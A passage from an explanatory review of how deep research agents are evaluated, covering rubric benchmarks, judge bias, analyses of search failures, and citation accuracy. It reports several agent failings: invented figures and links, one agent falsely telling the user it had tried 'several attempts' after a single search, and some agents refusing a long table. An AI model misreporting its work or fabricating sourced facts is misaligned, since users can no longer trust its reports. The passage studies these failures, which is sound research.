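Some testers have tried to make the questions more realistic. *DRACO* (2026) takes its tasks from how people use a widely available deep research product and scores the reports with rubrics that experts designed. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on what users need. However, Sharma and colleagues point out that models wrote its rubrics and people only reviewed them.

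*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on everyday and office requests. The team at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, paid crowd workers to write requests, used a model to filter them and had experts turn them into 203 research tasks, 102 in Chinese and 101 in English. The tasks cover seven areas, including competitor research, government data and everyday facts. The requests are closer to ordinary use than exam questions are, but the crowd workers made them up.

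The experts wrote 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, about 20 per task. About 40% name a specific figure, event or document. An invented example in the paper requires the report to state that a subscription plan cost 20 dollars a month on 30 June 2026. The criterion includes the right figure, so the judge does not have to look it up. Each criterion has a weight between 0 and 1, and the score for a task is the total weight of the criteria the report meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria for that task.

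Wang and colleagues tested 12 agents with the same harness and tools for searching, reading pages and running code. They ran each agent three times on every task. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 63.4% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 56.1%, while the other ten scored between 34.7% and 49.7%. Even GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks.

Many reports failed because they covered the topic fluently but left out a figure, date or source that the user had asked for. Agents also used data from after the cut-off date set in the question. In other cases, GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro stopped to ask the user a question and never delivered a report, because the harness had no user to reply. A real user might have welcomed the question, so these cases partly reflect the test's design.

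Wang and colleagues also asked people to rank whole reports by seven of the agents on 30 tasks. Their ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from the rubrics (Spearman's *ρ*, where 1 means identical rankings). The first four agents had the same places in both rankings, and only two of the 21 pairs of agents were ordered differently.

### Coverage of a subject

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced human authors with an automated process. They chose 48 Wikipedia articles, such as the one on Grameen Bank, from 24 fields and built a tree of related subjects around each by following links up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 selected parts of each tree and wrote a broad research question for each part, which is all the agent sees. It also turned every link into a criterion for checking whether the report covers that relationship. This produced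 144 tasks and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per task.

The score combines breadth, meaning how many main branches a report covers, and depth, meaning how far it follows a chain of related facts. For breadth, a link with others below it gets

*B* = 0.6 × (1 if the report covers this link, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × (average *B* of the links directly below)

Suppose a report covers three of the five final links below a branch. The branch scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 if the report also covers the link that leads to them, and 0.24 if it doesn't. The depth score gives extra weight to the best-covered chains and reduces the credit for facts that come after a gap. Overall coverage is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), so a report can't make up for very weak breadth with depth.

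This test measures coverage of Wikipedia more than professional practice, although Huang and colleagues present it as a test for professional research. A report gets no credit for evidence outside the tree. About 80% of the criteria are three links from the starting article, and a sensible author would leave many of those facts out. The best score, 57.0% for Claude Opus 5, therefore doesn't mean that the reports lacked 43% of what a reader needed. However, three experts who rated 72 of the reports mostly put them in the same order as the test. The correlation between test scores and the experts' ratings of overall quality, calculated within each task, averaged 0.83, compared with 0.60 when Huang and colleagues simply counted the criteria met.

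LifeSearch and DRBench Pro rank some of the same models differently:

| Model | LifeSearch | DRBench Pro | Source of information in DRBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4% | 47.8% | Developer's own web search |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.1% | 57.0% | Developer's own web search |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.5% | 36.5% | Developer's own web search |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.5% | 47.9% | Fixed copy of Wikipedia |
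| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.9% | 39.2% | Fixed copy of Wikipedia |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.1% | 45.3% | Fixed copy of Wikipedia |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by seven points on one test and trails it by nine on the other. LifeSearch often requires an exact figure, while DRBench Pro rewards wide coverage. The tests also use different harnesses and search tools. Qwen3.8 Max gained 11 points with a different harness and search limited to Wikipedia, perhaps because the criteria came from Wikipedia.

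### How accurately judges apply a rubric

All these scores depend on a model correctly judging whether a long report meets each criterion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 1,615 such judgments about research reports, taken from ResearchRubrics and two other tests. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the report meets and on those it doesn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5%. Judges were best on format and generally weaker on logic and facts. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic.

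On LifeSearch, the same Gemini model was right on only 84% of 402 criteria, the best result among 11 combinations of judge and settings. Part of the difference may be because Peng and colleagues had first removed about 6% of their criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. The LifeSearch experts initially disagreed on 65 of the 402 criteria, so some were probably hard for anyone to apply.

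Errors of this size push scores towards the middle. Suppose a judge is right 84% of the time, whether or not the report meets the criterion. A report that meets 90% of its criteria would then score

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 77%

and a perfect one only 84%. On that assumption, GPT-5.6 Sol's 63.4% would correspond to about 70% of the criteria, and its lead over Claude Opus 5 would be nearly 11 points instead of 7. Real judges may err more in one direction, which would move every score up or down.

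Running the judge several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. On LifeSearch, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. One version of Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99% of the criteria but was right on only 76%. Giving the judge fewer verdicts to choose from helps more. In ResearchRubrics, agreement between judges and people (measured by F1, averaged over the possible verdicts) was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

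### Length and polish

Longer reports tend to score higher. Across the 12 agents in LifeSearch, the correlation between report length and score was 0.60. Sharma and colleagues found weaker correlations among reports by the same agent, from 0.20 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents. A judge biased toward length would produce this pattern, but so would an unbiased one, because a longer report has room to meet more criteria.

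Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking seven models to write about 1,200 words on 24 of their tasks. Qwen3.8 Max, which had averaged 2,252 words, saw its score fall from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma 4 31B, which had averaged 643, wrote more and its score rose from 32.1% to 34.0%. The top three models stayed the same, though GLM 5.2 moved into first place. Length matters, but it explains only part of the differences in score. In the full test, Grok 4.5 came second with reports of about 1,700 words, while Perplexity's agent wrote nearly 9,000 and came sixth.

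Direct studies of judges differ on how much bias towards length remains. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost none in 21 judge models, whereas researchers had reported large effects in 2023. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. Length can also make a judge less accurate without raising its scores. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), judges' accuracy generally fell as deep research reports got longer, but not with every kind of text.

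A report's appearance can also influence a judge. Du and colleagues remove citation formatting before they run RACE because long or complicated citations affected the scores. Detailed rubrics limit the advantage of a polished style. In ResearchRubrics, only about 8% of the criteria concern communication quality, and a well-written report that omits a required figure still fails the criterion for that figure.

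### Judges and related models

A judge may prefer reports by models from its own family. This is hard to detect from scores alone, because a good model's reports deserve high marks from everyone. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) gets around this in a study of medical answers by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

bias = average rank from other judges − rank from the model's own judge

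If the other judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is +2. The answer's quality cancels out because every judge ranked the same text.

*FinReasoning* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B to judge 19 models on financial research. Each judge favoured models from its own family, DeepSeek more strongly, but the two ranked the models in much the same order. DeepResearch Bench was more exposed to this bias in 2025, because the judge and the winning agent were both versions of Gemini, which had also written the reference reports. Switching the judge to GPT-5.5 ended that overlap but may favour OpenAI's agents instead.

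When a judge model checks separate criteria, bias toward models from its own family does not necessarily decide the outcome. LifeSearch used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash still came last, though the bias may still have added a few points to its score.

A model can also have an advantage on a test written by a related model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote DRBench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 got the highest score on it. Huang and colleagues therefore rebuilt ten of the tasks with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. With only ten tasks, the smaller lead could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if models cover subjects more easily when a related model picked them.

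### What the rubric's authors did not foresee

A rubric covers only what its writers thought of. If an agent finds a decisive study on the airport question that none of them knew about, it may earn no extra points. It may also lose no points for inventing a statistic if no criterion mentions it.

Rubric authors try to leave room for good answers they didn't expect. Sharma and colleagues include examples in many criteria and tell the judge that the examples are not a complete list. In LifeSearch, criteria that name a particular recommendation are optional unless the question asked for it. Negative criteria catch some false or irrelevant material, but only the kinds the authors anticipated.

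When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their rubric criteria with extra detail and examples, agreement between the judge and people fell by about 20 points. Short examples written by people raised agreement by one to three points.

The people who ranked whole reports in LifeSearch could reward anything they found accurate or complete. If rubrics often missed what made reports good, these rankings would probably have differed more from the rubric rankings. This is some evidence that rubrics can be used to compare agents over many tasks. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge a single report, where one unexpected finding could matter more than all 20 criteria.

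### When the judge changes

The best judge on one test may not be the best on another. GPT-5.5 ranked first of three judges on DeepResearch Bench, but on LifeSearch it judged 79% of the criteria correctly at its high reasoning setting, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Reliability without Validity*, some judges' rankings changed by as many as 14 places between tests. Newer or larger judges aren't reliably better. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and found a clear gain only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Successive releases of the MiniMax model brought no clear gain.

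Agents' rankings seem to be more stable than their scores. The rankings mostly held in *FinReasoning*. Automated rankings can also come close to human ones without a fixed rubric. *DR-Arena* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents in pairs, making the questions harder until one agent clearly does better. Its ranking of six agents had a correlation of 0.94 with a leaderboard based on people's votes, the same as if two agents next to each other in the ranking had swapped places.

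A change of judge might erase a small lead, such as Meituan's 0.30 points on DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol's seven-point lead on LifeSearch would probably remain, particularly since people also ranked it first.

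## Where a long search goes wrong

A low score shows that a table is missing four universities or that a report is missing a figure, but someone has to read the agent's trajectory to find out why. Researchers who read trajectories keep finding the same few mistakes, most of which can be grouped by the stage of the search where they occur.

### Breaking down the question

An agent is unlikely to search later for something it left out of its plan. Wong and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to list the top five universities in five subject areas, with their rankings, websites, application deadlines and fees. It ran six searches, one for the subject areas and one for the best universities in each. Every query was sensible on its own, but none looked for the information needed in five of the table's eight columns.

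### Searching and reading

A query can be too broad, irrelevant or almost identical to one that has already failed. In a case from Yu and colleagues, an agent had to trace a band and a video. It searched for bands with "Saint" in their names, music videos about a mother's grief and national tragedies. It never opened a page and finally reported that it had failed.

Some agents rarely open the pages in their search results. When the snippets don't contain the answer, they rewrite the query instead. For the university table, a snippet might give a minimum grade of 3.0 without showing that the rule covers only doctoral students.

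An agent can also ignore evidence it already has. While researching the airport question, one agent received a snippet that put direct spending at Rapid City Regional Airport at $295 million in 2023. Its report gave $153 million and didn't mention the conflict. Agents can also accept evidence that doesn't apply. When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for Harvard's minimum grade in civil engineering, it found 3.0 out of 4.0 on a University of Houston page and entered that figure in Harvard's row.

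Agents sometimes get stuck reading irrelevant pages. An agent trying to identify the composer Ines Falk might focus on the clue about the cathedral spire and spend twenty steps reading about storm damage to churches.

### Deciding when to stop

Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to list annual growth for every country in sub-Saharan Africa from 2022 to 2024, using World Bank data. It ran one broad search, opened one page with figures for the whole region, and stopped, but it told the user that it had failed "after several attempts".

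An agent may also mistake an unsuccessful search for proof that nothing exists. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that searched for mutations in the gene RNLS linked to deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain. The first page of results had no direct match, so the agent concluded that there was no such evidence. It could have searched catalogues of genetic studies for amyloid deposits and then looked for RNLS in the results.

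Other agents stop to ask the user a question. Some of the 2025 models that Wong and colleagues tested asked the user to narrow the request, or refused because the table would be too long.

### Writing the answer

By the time an agent writes its answer, the user's instructions may be tens of thousands of tokens back in its history. The agent can then drift into side issues or ignore a limit the user set, often a date. If the user asked for last year's price, today's price is wrong even if the agent copied it correctly from the official page.

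Agents also fill gaps from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the entrance fees for US national parks in June 2025, and its search returned nothing. It entered $15 for Everglades National Park instead of marking the fee as unavailable.

An invented number is harder to spot in a report because it sits among real ones. The airport report quoted its sources' rates for two sizes of airport, 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat. At 500,000 seats, those rates give 5,700 and 2,500 jobs. The report gave 1,560, which matches neither.

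### Counting the failures

Yu and colleagues measured how often such failures occur. For hidden-fact tasks, they ran GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B in a harness called MiroFlow. Each model attempted 100 questions each from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch, and 103 from GAIA.

The researchers read a sample of trajectories and drew up categories of failure. They then gave GPT-5 each question, its correct answer and the agent's trajectory, and had it classify the failure, if there was one. The table gives the number of trajectories in each category.

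| Test | Agent | Poor queries | Snippets only | Evidence ignored | Irrelevant pages | Stopped early | No error | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | MiroThinker-30B | 47 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 17 | 17% |
| BrowseComp | GPT-5-mini | 41 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 14 | 15% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | MiroThinker-30B | 25 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 45 | 42% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | GPT-5-mini | 20 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 38 | 27 | 29% |
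| GAIA | MiroThinker-30B | 3 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 64 | 63% |
| GAIA | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 41 | 53 | 56% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | MiroThinker-30B | 4 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 72 | 73% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 75 | 19 | 41% |

On BrowseComp, both models failed mostly because of poor queries, which makes sense for a test whose questions deliberately leave out every easy search term. On the other three tests, GPT-5-mini usually stopped too early. MiroThinker-30B kept searching, but in 8 to 18 runs per test it overlooked evidence it had already found, compared with one or two runs for GPT-5-mini. Longer searches may contribute to this, since they give the model more text in which to miss something.

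For report tasks, Yu and colleagues ran two complete systems on the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench. A report could have more than one kind of error.

| | Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, using Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Unsupported synthesis | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored contradictions or favoured one source | 10 | 23 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |

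Of the 33 reports that ignored contradictions or favoured one source, 27 also contained unsupported claims. The two systems use different models and different harnesses, so the counts don't show whether the model or the harness causes drift or invention.

The usual scores barely reflect these differences. Open Deep Research produced more than three times as many error-free reports as Step Deep Research, but the two scored 53.6 and 48.0 on RACE, which doesn't check sources. A report can therefore contain invented figures and still score nearly as well as the reference report.

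### Recovering from errors

Yu and colleagues also looked for what they call system-level errors, which are faults in a single step. The agent may write a malformed request, use the wrong tool or run into a page that blocks automated readers. They counted these for MiroThinker-30B:

| Test | Steps without a system-level error | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 79% | 42% |
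| GAIA | 28% | 63% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 63% | 73% |

On GAIA, nearly three quarters of the steps had an error, yet the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents often recover, and that robustness depends more on noticing and correcting errors than on avoiding them.

Most of the GAIA errors were mild, however. About three quarters of them were poor choices of tool, such as pasting a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page. This wastes a step, but the agent can open the page in the next one. About 12 of the 42 steps in an average run were free of errors, and GAIA's easier questions need ten steps or fewer.

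Some of the errors may not be real, because the judge may have faulted the agent for not using tools it didn't have. Yu and colleagues write that the agent had only two tools, one for searching and one for fetching pages, but the judge's instructions list seven, including special ones for Wikipedia.

In the BrowseComp row, by contrast, three quarters of the steps were technically sound, but the agent still got 83% of the answers wrong. Correct tool use is therefore a poor predictor of whether a search will succeed, because the difficulty of the question matters more.

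Agents recover most easily from errors that produce a visible sign, such as an error message or an empty result. When the agent put Houston's grade in Harvard's row, no such sign appeared, so it had no reason to recheck the entry.

### How far to trust the labels

These counts come from weaker agents than those now in use. GPT-5-mini was the small version of its generation, and MiroThinker-30B is an open model from 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 answer about 90% of BrowseComp questions correctly, so they probably make fewer poor queries.

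The labelling also has problems. The categories for MiroThinker-30B add up to 106 on BrowseComp and 96 on BrowseComp-ZH, although each test had 100 questions. Yu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5's labels agreed with a person's.

The judge's access to the right answer is a more serious concern. Its instructions define a success partly as having found everything that matches the correct answer, so a careless run that ended well could easily have passed as error-free. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, the share of error-free runs is within five percentage points of the share of right answers, but because of this problem, the close match is weak evidence that good process leads to good answers.

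*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) marked errors in separate parts of each run and found at least one in 36.9% of the successful runs. MiroThinker-30B got 73 questions right on xbench-DeepSearch. If the same share of those runs had contained an error, only about 46 would have been clean, but GPT-5 judged 72 runs error-free. Marking each part of a run will turn up more small errors than looking for one main failure, so the difference doesn't prove that GPT-5 was biased.

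On xbench-DeepSearch, GPT-5-mini gave 41 right answers but had only 19 error-free runs, so at least 22 right answers came from runs that the judge had marked as faulty. The model may have known or guessed these answers after a short search. Its 75 early stops therefore did not all lead to wrong answers.

Even a strong model often fails to identify where a search went wrong. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could find the decisive mistake in failed runs that people had already labelled. GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable step 52% of the time with the best existing method and 59% with the paper's own method. The task was harder than Yu and colleagues' because GPT-5.5 wasn't given the right answer and had to name a particular step. The results still suggest treating a judge's labels as rough proportions.

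### When the decisive mistake happens

Liang and colleagues collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on five tests. With the help of a model that proposed candidates, four researchers marked the earliest step in each run where a correction would have made the right answer reachable. In 45.9% of the runs, that step came in the final third of the run.

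*Explore Before Committing* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to the exploration stage, before the agent had a reliable direction. Both results can be true, because exploration can take up most of the run on a hard puzzle, so a failure at that stage can still come late. Liang and colleagues also included tests other than BrowseComp, where the agent may find a direction quickly and go wrong later.

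Mishandling candidate answers was the most common cause in their collection, at 27.2%. For the Falk question, that could mean ruling out Falk too soon or keeping a composer who doesn't fit one of the clues. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* also found that gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but runs with these gaps failed less often than runs with rarer errors, such as a missed check, a misread condition or an early idea that the agent never dropped. An agent can often find missing evidence later, but it stops looking once it has accepted a wrong answer.

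### Finding papers and organising them

To write a literature survey, an agent must find the important papers and then arrange them under sensible headings. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately. It used 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, each with a diagram of its categories. Annotators matched 3,815 cited papers to those categories.

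In the first test, seven agents received only the topic of each survey. OpenAI's o3 did best and found 20.9% of the papers the experts had cited, about 11 of 53 per survey. Only 29% of the papers it listed were in the survey. In 119 of 504 runs, an agent found the survey itself, whose reference list would have helped it a great deal. In a later test of three newer agents, the best result rose to only 25.1% of the cited papers. The newer agents improved mainly by listing more papers, which lowered the share that were in the survey.

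These figures probably exaggerate the weakness, because two experts writing on the same topic would cite somewhat different papers. Zhang and colleagues tested people on organising papers but not on finding them, so there is no human score to compare with the 25%.

In the second test, models received the same papers the experts had used. The experts' hierarchies averaged 4.86 levels, from the broadest heading down to the narrowest. In 70 sets of runs, the models averaged between 3.0 and 4.0 levels. Two people who did the same task for ten of the surveys averaged 4.6 and 4.7, so the instructions alone don't explain the models' shallower hierarchies.

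Asking for more levels did not help. GPT-5 reached 4.86 levels when the prompt set a target, but two thirds of its lowest categories then held only one paper, compared with 17% in the experts' versions. Its agreement with the experts' grouping fell from 29% to 15%, where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match.

The models were much better at sorting papers into groups. On the ten surveys that two people also organised, the models' grouping agreed with the experts' at 36%, while the two people agreed with each other at only 23%. The models had more trouble working out which broader ideas connect the groups, and a better search engine would not fix that.

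### What remains in the newest models

Agents have almost stopped writing requests that the software can't parse. Even MiroThinker-30B wrote only 22 in 4,666 steps on BrowseComp. Agents still run into blocked pages because the obstacle is on the website's side. These pages caused about a third of MiroThinker-30B's system-level errors on the same test.

Stopping too early also seems to be less common. LifeSearch, the test of everyday and office requests, includes three pairs of older and newer models from the same series. Wang and colleagues recorded how many rounds of decisions each one took:

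| Older model | Rounds | Score | Newer model | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 41.9% | Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 56.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 37.1% | GLM-5.3 | 22 | 49.2% |
| Hy3 | 31 | 38.9% | Hy4 Preview | 40 | 49.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol took the most rounds, 86, and had the highest score. Across all 12 agents, the rank correlation between rounds and score was 0.76, though Hy3 took more rounds than GLM-5.3 and scored ten points lower. The newer models surely improved in other ways too, so the extra rounds explain only part of their gain.

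Most of the remaining failures on LifeSearch involve the user's instructions. Agents miss details, use information from after the cut-off date, or ask questions of a user who can't reply. Hy4 Preview was particularly prone to ignoring the cut-off date. Agents tested on WideSearch a year earlier also asked questions that went unanswered. Wang and colleagues give no counts, so it isn't clear which of the three failures loses the most points.

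Incomplete collection persists as well, as the later *TaxoBench* results show.

### Designs that prevent some of these failures

If the agent writes down its plan, a person or another model can compare it with the request before the search begins and notice that no step covers the application fees.

Separate contexts help later in the search because an agent that researches only one part of the question is less likely to lose sight of the original request.

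With a coverage check, an agent decides when to stop based on what it has found instead of on the model's estimate that it has done enough. SearchOS does this for tables by sending helpers to cells that have no supporting passage. The check works only for items already on the list. In OpenRouter's search for clinics in Fresno, a coverage check could have shown that a clinic's opening hours were missing, but not that the agent had overlooked three other clinics.

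When a model rewrites a whole finished report to fix one section, it may drop a correct figure from another. Some systems therefore use targeted revision, which lets the model change only the faulty part.

#### LongCat-DeepResearch

Meituan's system combines most of these ideas. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes four stages:

1. Three planning agents search briefly and each propose a plan. A model merges the proposals, a critic looks for missing questions or cases, and a reviser adds them. The resulting document, called a ResearchSpec, gives every section its scope, its questions, the names or cases it must cover and some possible sources.
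2. Research agents take one section each and work in parallel. Each has its own context, which holds the user's question, the whole plan and its assignment. The agent that does the research also writes the section, so nobody has to condense its findings for a separate writer.
3. Ordinary software joins the sections in order.
4. A global editor reads the full draft, looks for conflicts and repetition, and decides which section should treat each shared topic in detail. Local editors then rewrite only the sections assigned to them.

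One test task was to review methods for managing investments. The merged plan had 19 subsections but left out a line of work called "Deep Portfolio Theory". The critic flagged the omission, the reviser added the topic, and the final report had a passage on it. Later, two sections described the same 1992 finding by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. The global editor kept the detailed account in one section and had the other shortened to a brief mention. The shortened passage refers readers to "S1.5", an internal label that doesn't appear in the heading it points to. The report left out two other topics that the test required.

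Meituan's researchers then removed parts of the design to see how much each contributed:

| Version | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.7 | 79.1 |
| One planner and one reviser | 44.7 | 74.5 |
| One research agent for the whole report | 45.6 | 78.5 |
| No editing | 48.6 | 78.0 |

Planning made the largest difference. Using separate contexts raised the score by three points on one test and by less than one on the other, and editing had little effect on the scores.

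Further planning brought mixed results. In an experiment on some of the ResearchRubrics questions, the researchers measured both how much of the rubric the plan covered and how well the finished report scored:

| Planning | Plan coverage | Report score | Score on implicit requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 53.8% | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Three plans merged | 60.5% | 85.1 | 87.1 |
| One round of criticism added | 63.1% | 84.3 | 82.8 |
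| Two rounds of criticism added | 62.5% | 84.9 | 88.0 |

Merging three plans improved both measures. The rounds of criticism made the plans slightly more complete but did not improve the reports. This may be because longer assignments spread the research agents' effort more thinly. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since the score on implicit requirements fell by more than four points after one round and recovered after the next.

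More editing didn't consistently raise scores. One round with an improved editor lowered the average score on two tests from 70.9 to 70.2, while three rounds raised it to 72.2. Readability scores, assigned by a model, rose slightly with each round.

The whole design had a much larger effect than any single part. With the same older LongCat model, replacing a simple search loop with this workflow raised the average across three tests from 47.0 to 58.1. Switching to the newer model raised it to 62.1. The loop and the workflow may not have used the same amount of computing, so some of the 11-point gain may come from doing more work rather than organising it better.

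The plan can't change once the research agents start. They can look further within their own sections, but if one discovers that the question should have been divided differently, the system can't start over. That is a reasonable compromise for a report whose main topics are clear from the start. It would work badly for the Falk question, where each discovery determines what to search for next.

#### Repairing a failed search

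Another approach is to repair a search after it fails. Liang and colleagues had a model identify the decisive mistake in a failed run and write instructions for avoiding it. The agent then resumed with those instructions. On the LiveBrowseComp test, this fixed 17.4% of the open model Kimi-K2.6's failed runs and raised its accuracy from 34.0% to 45.1%.

The model diagnosed mistakes in runs already known to have failed, but an ordinary user wouldn't know which runs had failed. Without reference answers, a system would first have to detect the failed runs, and it might also try to repair some answers that were already right.

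## Whether the sources support what the agent says

Readers tend to trust a claim more when it has a link beside it. Whether the link deserves that trust depends on five questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Does the cited page exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Is the claim true?
4. Is the source a good one?
5. If sources conflict, did the agent weigh them?

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a test made of unsolved biomedical questions, gives a real example of a roughly correct claim whose citation doesn't support it. An agent wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic disease stayed at about 91%, and cited a paper by its number in a medical database. The number leads to a real article, but the article is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The quality of the eye study doesn't matter here, and a single citation can't show whether the agent weighed other evidence.

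A cited source can also support a claim that is wrong. If an agent accurately copies a job figure from an airport's own brochure, the page exists and supports the claim, but the figure may be inflated.

### Links that lead nowhere

Software can check whether a page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers that ten commercial models and agents gave to the DeepResearch Bench questions. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed; if not, the model or agent had probably invented the address.

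In reports from OpenAI's deep research, 10.1% of the links were dead and 3.5% had no archived copy. For Google's agent, which then ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 18.5% and 13.3%. Rao and colleagues count links with no archived copy as invented and call the resulting rates lower bounds. But the rates could be too high, because some of those links may have led to real pages that nobody archived.

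These were 2025 products, and the problem is easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small link-checking program, the share of dead links in their answers fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of the links, mostly because websites blocked it or charged for access.

Citations that don't support the agent's claim are a larger problem than broken links. Of 4,863 citations in Jeong's test, only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% didn't support the claim according to one model judge, and 10.6% according to a judge from another model family.

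### Citation precision and recall

Testers use two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations, counting only claims that need a source. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them.

Suppose a report on the airport question makes ten claims that need a source, and eight of them have citations, 12 in total. A checker reads the cited pages and finds that six claims are fully supported, so citation recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Nine of the 12 citations help support their claims, so citation precision is 9 out of 12, or 75%. An agent that attached one good citation to one claim and none to the other nine would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%.

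Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, report both figures for systems that write literature surveys automatically. All five systems ran on the same model, MiMo-V2.5:

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSurvey | 63.0% | 56.9% |
| SurveyForge | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| LiRA | 44.2% | 22.7% |
| AutoSurvey | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| SurveyX | 19.4% | 12.5% |

DeepSurvey reads whole papers instead of abstracts, assigns papers to each section before it writes, and checks the citations after every paragraph. Even so, more than a third of its claims lacked full support. MiMo-V2.5 also judged the citations, although DeepSurvey still ranked first with judges from other model families.

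General research agents have similar trouble. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. The figure was 48% for GPT-5.4 and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

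The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not belong to. A claim also fails if the judge is uncertain.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. The share of supported claims fell as the limit rose:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
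|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The figures for two calls may be based on very few citations, but both models also got worse between 10 and 150 calls. On WideSearch, more searching made tables more complete. These results are compatible because an agent with more pages in its history can find more items and still lose track of which page supports which claim.

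In a multi-agent system, support can also disappear when one agent passes material to another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's output with its input in three open systems. Agents that extracted or summarised material from one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled passages, while one that summarised all of a query's results together made mistakes in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the lead agent introduced about 85% of the errors in final reports. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source that a helper had supplied. Citation recall rose by about five points when Hirsch and colleagues told the lead agent to avoid uncited material and gave it original passages instead of helpers' notes.

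### Checking whether a claim is true

FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, misses uncited claims and any error that the cited page shares. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, therefore use a second agent to check reports against the web:

1. The checking agent divides the report into parts.
2. It extracts statements that someone could verify, such as those with numbers, dates, events or names, whether or not they have a citation.
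3. It searches the web for evidence on each statement, keeping the surrounding text and the original task in view.
4. It labels the statement "right" if the evidence supports it, "wrong" if the evidence contradicts it, and "unknown" if there isn't enough evidence.
5. The score is the number of right statements divided by the number of all statements.

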